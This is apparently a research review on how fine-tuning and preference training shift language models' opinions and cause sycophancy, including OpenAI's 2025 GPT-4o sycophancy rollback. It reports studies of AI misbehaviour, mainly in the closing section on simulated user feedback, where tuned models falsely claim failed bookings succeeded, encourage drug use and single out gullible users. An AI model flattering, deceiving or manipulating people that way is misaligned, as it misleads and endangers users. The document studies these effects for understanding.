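Bhatia and colleagues first applied SFT to four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3. They trained each model on one of two public collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Alpaca contains short tasks with answers written by another OpenAI model. Both collections are meant to teach general instruction-following, not opinions.

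Training on the WildChat and Alpaca datasets changed models' opinions. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, the share of its answers on immigration that took a neutral stance rose by 38 percentage points, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral (+1 point) but did become more supportive of immigration (+15 points).

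These shifts match the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Some of the model's new neutrality therefore probably came from copying GPT-3.5's refusals.

SFT may matter as much in far larger models. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2026 that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the released versions on safety tests, including dilemmas where a model could misbehave. The tests did not cover moral or political opinions, and the researchers caution against extending the result to other model families.

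### Ordinary preference data moves positions less

Bhatia and colleagues then tuned their SFT models on two standard preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm) and SimPO. UltraFeedback contains ratings of model answers for helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and it mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

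They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 after tuning on UltraFeedback, but harder to accept for climate change, where support for action rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO. The SimPO increase is about 70% as large as the shift on immigration that they treat as a strong effect of SFT. The neutral share also fell in all nine combinations of method and topic reported for UltraFeedback, so the models became more willing to take a side.

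The researchers think the shifts were smaller because the two answers in a pair usually take similar positions. They estimated the stance of each answer in both datasets and found little difference within most pairs. The preferred answer might be longer, friendlier or better organised, but it rarely took the opposite side from the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns about style but gets only a weak signal about which position to take on immigration or abortion.

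### Pairs that separate opposing positions

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made preference data in which the two answers disagreed. They collected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. They marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and as rejected throughout the other. The table shows how much the share of answers taking the preferred stance changed in the smallest Llama model, after SFT on WildChat.

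| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO moved the model's positions a long way toward either support or opposition. On abortion, a model that had nearly always stayed neutral usually took the side preferred in the data after DPO. SimPO moved the model toward support on some topics but hardly ever toward opposition, and PPO left its positions mostly unchanged.

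Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the positions set by SFT, and they attribute this to its penalty on departing from the reference model. Positions moved more when they weakened the penalty. But PPO doesn't reliably preserve a model's opinions. In the results for models first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 and to religious belief by 0.50, both more than DPO did. (The paper prints identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, probably through a copying error, so it is unclear which one moved.) DPO also ran at a learning rate 20 times higher than PPO and SimPO, so each training step could change the model more. That difference alone might explain much of the contrast in the table.

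The artificial pairs are extreme, but ordinary datasets also contain pairs that separate values. In a later paper, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) searched six public preference datasets, including the two from the earlier experiments, for such pairs. For each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, they collected 4,000 pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They then used DPO to tune models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, and tested the models on scenarios that set two values against each other.

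The models consistently moved toward the value they were trained on. A full dataset that barely moves a model's positions can therefore contain a subset that moves them reliably. Training on one value also shifted others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how far training on one affected the other. The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

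### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Bhatia and colleagues used entirely one-sided data, but real raters often disagree. Liu and colleagues varied the balance between opposing views in their data. They used Pew survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups chose answers on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats versus Republicans, college graduates versus people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

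For each pair of groups, they rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways for training and held out the other half. They then built 11 versions of the training data, lowering the share of examples with the first group's majority answer from 100% to 0% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each version, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Only the last stage used the mixture being tested, and any earlier stage used an even mixture.

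The table averages their amplification scores (how much further the models leaned than their data) over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

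When 60% of the DPO pairs favoured the Democratic answer, the Llama model's answers matched the Democrats' on 75% of the covered questions where they matched either party's. When 70% of the pairs on the education questions favoured the graduates' answer, the model's answers matched the graduates' on 97%.

On the other questions, the figures are negative because the models' answers were less one-sided than the data. The models still moved toward the larger group, especially as a group's share of the data rose from 30% to 70%. Beyond that range, more one-sided data made little difference.

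The path with GRPO last, after DPO, amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO had already made the models so confident that most of the answers GRPO compares would be the same, leaving it little to learn from. The ranking of the paths is less certain than the amplification. Recalculating the scores from full answer probabilities lowered them for every path, and most for SFT.

Amplification persisted when general exam questions were added to the SFT data, even at five for every opinion question. It also persisted when tuning started from models that already worked as assistants.

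Models that reasoned before answering did not exaggerate the imbalance. Their agreement with each group stayed close to that group's share of the data, and their opinions on questions the data didn't cover moved less. But these models had also been trained on reasoning, because the SFT and DPO examples included a short justification that GPT-5.4 had written for each group's answer. So the result doesn't show that turning on reasoning after training would undo a leaning the model already has.

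### Opinions or option numbers?

These shifts can't all be safely read as changes of opinion. The models answered by giving an option's number, and they had partly learned to prefer high or low numbers, which on these scales often go with one group's views. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so a model trained on Democratic answers could look more Republican. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, often greatly. The preference for high or low numbers may also explain some of the carry-over to questions not covered in training.

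Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They showed the options in both orders and averaged the results to control for order effects. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model toward one end at a time, using SFT for all three and DPO or RLHF for some.

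With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They did so even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The shift also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. One-sided training can therefore change something more general than a preference for certain numbers.

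This carry-over was stronger than in the survey experiments, perhaps because a single principle applied to all the training questions. A party's majority positions on a hundred survey questions share no such principle.

Dierking and colleagues also found that as training went on, the models became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, a problem that a neutral questionnaire would not reveal. On most of the questions where they failed, the models could no longer reliably tell which answer matched which side, so refusal was not the main reason. Extra training on recognising the two sides restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' own leaning. If the same thing happened in Dana's case, a user who asked for an answer that put loyalty to friends first might still get the testers' advice.

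### Removing a leaning

Liu and colleagues tested how much opposing opinion it takes to correct a model that leans too far toward one group. They used party questions and models that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning always brought the model to an even balance, whatever its starting position, when each side supplied 40% to 60% of the new examples.

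The result of DPO depended much more on the models' starting position. An even mixture left the models near that position. The Llama model trained only on Republican answers became balanced when 70% of the new pairs favoured the Democratic answer, and moved to the Democratic side at 80%.

GRPO could fail completely, as when the same wholly Republican model stayed Republican even though GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers. If none of the model's sampled answers is Democratic, GRPO has nothing to reward. When DPO came between SFT and GRPO, no mixture in the GRPO stage could restore balance for four of the 11 starting models in the Llama family, five in Qwen and eight in OLMo.

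Even a successful correction can leave some of a model's old leaning in place. Liu and colleagues studied Llama models that a second stage of training had switched from one party to the other, and removed half of the change that this stage had made to the models' weights. On average, 59% of the Democratic answers reverted to Republican in models that had started out Republican, and 48% of the Republican answers reverted to Democratic in models that had started out Democratic. In models that had favoured the same party throughout, 1% of answers or fewer switched party.

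### Passing a leaning to another model

Companies often train a model on the answers of another, usually larger, model, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether political leanings pass to the second model when the answers have nothing to do with politics. They took pairs of Llama models that leaned toward opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on those answers.

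The smaller models picked up a little of the leaning. On covered questions, the two models in each original pair differed by about 63 percentage points in how often they sided with a given group. The models trained on their answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, depending on the model family. The difference had the same direction for every training path, pair of groups, student model and type of test. This included the mathematics problems with free-form answers, so a preference for certain option numbers can't be the whole explanation. An effect this small would be hard to notice in a single model, but it means a team can't assume that removing all the opinion questions from the data also removes the leaning.

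### Why the two studies fit together

Most of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their data. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same side in the ordinary datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, but came from groups with opposing majorities in every DPO pair that Liu and colleagues used. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs of that kind, DPO moved their models' positions too. Both studies also found that SFT changes positions readily.

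The reinforcement learning results from Bhatia and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues are harder to compare. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, rewarded the model directly for giving one group's answer, applied no penalty and set the learning rate ten times higher. This second set-up encourages and allows much larger changes in a model's opinions, so a larger shift under GRPO doesn't contradict a small one under PPO.

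### What this implies for ethics testing

None of these experiments used testers' ratings of ethics scenarios, so applying them to the five testers is an inference. The testers' ratings seem closer to the data that separates opposing positions than to ordinary preference data. When one answer tells Dana to report her friend and the other tells her to keep quiet, the testers are mostly choosing between positions, as a moral dilemma is designed to make them do. An ordinary request, such as help with a cover letter, rarely produces two answers with opposite values.

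If the comparison holds, DPO on the testers' ratings should move the model's moral positions substantially, especially on the dilemmas they test and reword. Its positions on other dilemmas would probably shift less, unless the testers apply the same principle everywhere, such as putting honesty before loyalty. Their ratings would then more closely resemble the data of Dierking and colleagues, and the model might apply that principle to topics they never tested. Mixing the ratings into a much larger set of ordinary tasks might not prevent the shift. If the testers also write example answers for SFT, those answers could set the model's position before anyone compares pairs of responses.

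The removal results suggest that the team would also struggle to correct a mistake. If the testers later recruited enough people with the opposite view to split the ratings evenly, further DPO might barely change the model's positions. A new round of SFT on balanced examples would be a better choice.

The effect may be smaller in practice. The testers compare two answers from the same model, and many pairs will give Dana the same advice in different words, much like ordinary preference data. Two hundred ratings a week for six weeks make 1,200, fewer than the 2,500 training examples on party in the survey experiments, the 4,000 pairs per value in the project on Anthropic's constitution and the 9,453 in the experiment with artificial answers. Real testers are also less consistent than a program that always labels the same side as preferred.

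The survey questions also measure moral views imperfectly. Many concern public policy or personal experience, and comparing only the most common answers can hide how similar two groups are. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans had different most common answers but nearly the same spread of answers. Abortion and the death penalty are closer to the testers' subject, but a person's general position on either is not advice to someone in Dana's situation.

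Most of the models were also far smaller than the assistants that companies release. The clearest evidence from larger models is that DPO moved the values of models with around 30 billion parameters when the two responses in each preference pair differed on those values. The Gemini results suggest that SFT matters at full scale, but they cover only safety. No one has measured how far a few people's ratings could move the moral positions of a model that size.

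## Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Many researchers trace sycophancy to preference feedback. Raters often favour answers that agree with the user, so a model tuned on their choices learns to agree. But preference tuning comes late in training, and a model may already be sycophantic by then. Some developers now publish the versions of a model saved after each stage, so researchers can test when sycophancy appears. Their results conflict, largely because they have tested different behaviours.

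### An early disagreement about base models

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the biography test described earlier on models of different sizes. In one example, a researcher rejects the claim that most work in her field is on the wrong track. Larger models sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. RLHF made little difference, and the tendency appeared even in models trained without it.

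This result startled the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, because a base model (one with pretraining only) has little reason to expect that an assistant will share the user's opinion. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist put the same questions about language research to OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. A commenter with access to GPT-4's base version measured 56.7% for that model. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

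An Anthropic researcher asked whether the two analyses had counted agreement differently, but recounting by Anthropic's method gave similar results. Matching Anthropic's prompt more closely moved davinci's score by three points and davinci-002's by one. Another commenter suggested that a base model continues the kind of text its prompt resembles, and that people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others. If so, both results could be right, since the two companies' models were trained on different text.

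### Three open models, stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. SycEval tests whether models give in to objections, and the Perez test checks whether they agree with stated opinions. The ELEPHANT score used here averages several habits in open-ended replies, such as validating the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions.

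| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
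| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The researchers conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

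The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages on the Perez test, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still score about 50%. If we count only agreement above 50%, then after SFT Tülu 3 had 83% of its preference-tuned level and OLMo 3 had 68% of its final level.

OLMo 3 is the clearest exception to the general pattern, because preference tuning raised its score on all three tests. Its score on the Perez test rose by 13.9 points between SFT and the final model, but only 2.2 of those points came from DPO. The other 11.7 came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers mainly use to improve skills such as mathematics. It is unclear why that stage would make a model agree with people's opinions.

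Changes on some prompts were also larger than the averages show. Some ELEPHANT prompts are Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated these posters from 74% to 88%, and the share that avoided direct guidance from 66% to 84%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to about 70%. If Dana's friend asked such a model about the padded expenses, it would probably offer more comfort and less direct advice, but question more of the friend's account.

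To look for the source in the training data, the researchers also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT.

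This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because SFT and DPO use their examples differently and we can't tell from the number of examples which stage had more effect. In all three model families, the chosen answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did.

### Following a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from using the word "sycophancy" for two behaviours. A model can defer to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". It can also give up its own answer after the user objects. They tested both behaviours in 13 model versions from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and the models trained from it.

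Every base model already deferred to claims, and a professor's claim moved it more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten pairs of claims in each lineage and four sets of questions, the tuned model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. In three lineages, tuning still raised the log-odds added by the user's or professor's opinion, beyond the effect of merely mentioning an option, from about one unit to between two and four. The effect hardly grew in the Llama 3.1 lineage.

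The tendency to give in to objections followed a different pattern across training stages. When the user only expressed doubt, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their weakly held answers, and some gave up many firmly held ones. Tülu 3 gave in most often after SFT and less often after DPO. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developers of OLMo 3, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model.

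This distinction explains much of the early conflict, because Perez and colleagues tested agreement with a view stated in the prompt, while other researchers challenged assistants in conversation. It does not immediately explain the SycEval results, where base models gave in more than their tuned versions. But Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, appears in both SycEval and Yao's study. It gave up 59% of its correct answers on SycEval, but no more than about 20% when Yao's simulated user objected without naming another answer. SycEval's objections suggest a wrong answer and sometimes cite invented evidence for it. When Yao's simulated user also named a wrong answer, the model switched to it about half the time. The model seems to keep its answer when a user only expresses doubt, but to be more easily swayed when the user proposes a different answer, even as part of an objection.

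Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more of the sycophancy to tuning. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier reply from the model. In four of five families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as the tuned model. In OLMo 2, the share of known answers lost this way rose from 5.3% before SFT to 57.7% after.

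The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to write some of the pretraining data and filter the rest, so the base model may have picked up assistant-like behavior. Newer base models were probably also trained on many chatbot conversations, so we can no longer conclude that a base model's sycophancy came from ordinary human writing.

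Studies of models' internals also find that both pretraining and tuning contribute to sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, in Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The most influential heads in later layers had almost the same effect in both versions, but in early layers the tuned model's strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a pattern for sycophancy extracted from early versions of a model still influenced the finished assistant's behaviour when added to its internal activity.

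### Preference pairs that look harmless

Blank and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that preference tuning can make models more sycophantic. DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers from 12% to 32%, although the training pairs did not visibly reward agreement. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect seems to depend on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

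The researchers removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, choosing those that a data-tracing method had linked most closely to the increase, but this had little effect. Only 11 of all the pairs contained a factual correction from the user, and none of these showed the model giving in wrongly. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full increase.

The same DPO stage of the same model added only 3.3 points on SycEval. The results probably differ because SycEval puts more pressure on the model. Its objections already made the SFT version give in about 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues mostly used short challenges that supplied neither an alternative answer nor an argument, and the SFT version usually withstood them. A developer could therefore judge the same tuning nearly harmless or seriously damaging, depending on the test.

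The effect also depends on how developers make the preference pairs. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used answers from a varied pool of models and GPT as the judge, slightly reduced sycophancy in this test, as it did on SycEval. Blank and colleagues then made new pairs for the same prompts, using a large Qwen model to write all the chosen answers and a much smaller one to write all the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs more than doubled the sycophancy rate.

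These results don't directly test the effect of human raters. In OLMo 3's preference data, model size determined the preferred response in about half the pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. A small effect at this stage is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people do the rating. Human preferences may also have influenced the model earlier, during SFT, because much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had already been tuned on preferences. A model can thus learn sycophancy from SFT data when that sycophancy originated in human feedback on another company's model.

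### Moral scenarios

Most of these tests use questions with correct answers, but Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 240 short moral accounts to track 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages. In one account, the narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and uses peanuts instead of chocolate chips. The researchers insert "wrong" or "acceptable" as the model's earlier verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

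The measure is how much more often the model changes its first verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. It counts any change, including welcome ones such as dropping "acceptable" in the cookie case, so it captures how easily pressure changes a model's verdict, which is broader than sycophancy.

In most lineages, models already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training (SFT and everything after it) began. OLMo 3's developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining, and within 2,000 training steps the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the effect stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between the base and the final model, the effect typically changed by about 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

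Post-training had a much clearer influence on which scenarios made a model yield. In the cookie case, two assistants built on the same Llama base model differed sharply. When the opposing opinion was added, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's own assistant rose only from 49% to 60%. Where developers used both SFT and DPO, the SFT version predicted part of the final model's pattern of yielding across scenarios, and the DPO version predicted most of it. Another assistant trained from the same base model predicted it much less well.

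### Training for warmth

Developers can also make a model more sycophantic without preference comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then used SFT to train five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers.

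When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. They also made about 7 points more errors on questions with no stated belief or emotion, so some of the increase was a general loss of accuracy. The remaining 4 points or so are a better estimate of the added sycophancy. When users expressed an emotion along with the false belief, the warm models made 12.1 points more errors than the originals.

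To check whether the retraining itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and test, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, but the result makes it unlikely that retraining on this data would have had the same effect whatever the style.

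Testers who mean only to choose a tone could do something similar by accident, by writing example answers that reassure Dana before advising her or by preferring such answers when they compare pairs. Results from the warm models suggest that a kinder tone can also make a model less likely to contradict people.

### How this fits the theory of amplification

Shapira and colleagues' theory covers only how preference tuning changes a model's rate of agreement, not where the rate before tuning came from. Preference tuning can therefore amplify sycophancy without being its largest source.

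A small rise in agreement from a high starting point can hide a substantial preference for agreement in the testers' ratings. Suppose a model agrees with the user on 80% of dilemmas after SFT and on 88% after preference tuning. Most of the final rate was there before the testers rated anything, and their ratings added only 8 points. But the odds of agreement rose from 4:1 to about 7.3:1. In the two-answer case from earlier, the same reward gap and optimisation pressure would have taken an evenly split model from 50% to 65%.

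High starting points can't explain every small effect, because some scores fell when they had plenty of room to rise. For example, preference tuning lowered Tülu 3's SycEval score from 50.9% to 45.1%. This fits the theory if the reward favours corrections over agreement, but nobody has measured the reward gaps for these models, so the results don't confirm the theory.

### What a team can change at the feedback stage

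The five testers start from a model that someone else has pretrained and probably fine-tuned. To measure how much sycophancy their ratings add, they need to score that model before tuning it, both when the user states an opinion in the question and when the user objects to the answer.

Careful ratings may not remove sycophancy that the model already has, though preference tuning can reduce it, as it did in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. The team also has some control over where the answers come from. If the current model writes both answers in a pair, the difference that Blank and colleagues found between large and small models can't arise. If the team uses a stronger model to supply better answers, it should first check how often that model gives in to objections.

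The published percentages may not apply to a large commercial assistant, because most of the open models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and found that instruction tuning made some small models easier to talk out of correct answers but usually had the opposite effect on large ones. GPT-4o's results after warmth training show that large models can also become more sycophantic, but no published study follows a leading commercial model through every stage of training.

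For ethics scenarios, an average score isn't enough even with a good starting measurement, because Huang and Cai's work suggests that the team's tuning could change which dilemmas the model gives in on without changing the overall rate. The model might give in less often on the nurse's dosing error and more often on the dilemma about Dana. The testers would have to compare the two versions scenario by scenario to notice this. They can also use an earlier version to decide which scenarios to check. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of scenarios on which the DPO version of Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model gave in most, and 90% of them were also on the final model's list. The overlap was 50% for a list from another assistant built on the same base model.

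## What happens when live users supply the feedback

Unlike paid annotators, users rate answers for free, by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart during real conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added these clicks to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the updated model within days of its release. This is probably the best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial assistant, because OpenAI published two accounts of it.

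### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

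The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. In an "early assessment", OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

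Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or compares the model with a copy trained without the clicks. OpenAI has therefore established when it released the update, what it added and how the model behaved, but not how much of the behaviour came from the clicks. Shapira and colleagues call such accounts consistent with their theory of amplification, and the published evidence supports no stronger claim.

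An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, and the click-based reward scores it 1 point above. If clicks carry 10% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.17 points behind overall. If they carry 30%, it is 0.09 points ahead. At β = 10, a model that started out evenly split would flatter 15% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. The primary reward's penalty for flattery is the same in both cases, but its weight falls from 90% to 70%.

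Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

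Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If that happened before the release, as the reporters imply, someone had already identified the problem. They also report that staff who examined the update afterwards blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked, a firmer conclusion than the one OpenAI published.

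The rollback restored a version from late March that still showed some sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept the March version to preserve its gains in science and coding. Anyone who measured drift from March to April would have missed the sycophancy already present in March.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, rely more on hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions earlier and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic answers in targeted tests later fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to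 under 6% with its successor, GPT-5.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the Keep4o campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many writers also resented losing the choice of model. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed users felt but not how common those feelings were.

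OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported that the campaign was still going in October, when its main petition had 23,930 signatures (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). About 30 people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. Others wanted the company to publish the model's weights so that people could run it without OpenAI.

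Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign's first eight months and found that complaints went well beyond access to include changes in how the model behaved while it was still in service. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had picked.

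These protests also became feedback. OpenAI says that comments from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaigners chose to speak up, much as other users choose to click feedback buttons, and neither group is a representative sample of the model's users. A company can make a model warmer without making it sycophantic, but the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it should test for sycophancy when it does.

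### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of users' clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested that effect with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate its answers. They then tuned it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers individually marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the rating and tuning until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

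The researchers built four settings in which a careful or honest answer could cost the model approval:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and likes being encouraged.
- A user asks for a booking. The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the failure.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and has a good experience at first if they do.
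- A user asks a political question whose wording gives away their opinion.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. It left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with even extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. This behaviour earns the most reward. Tuning can produce it because the description is part of the prompt, and tuning can make an answer more likely after one kind of prompt without making it more likely after others. In most of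 the experiments, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that hint.

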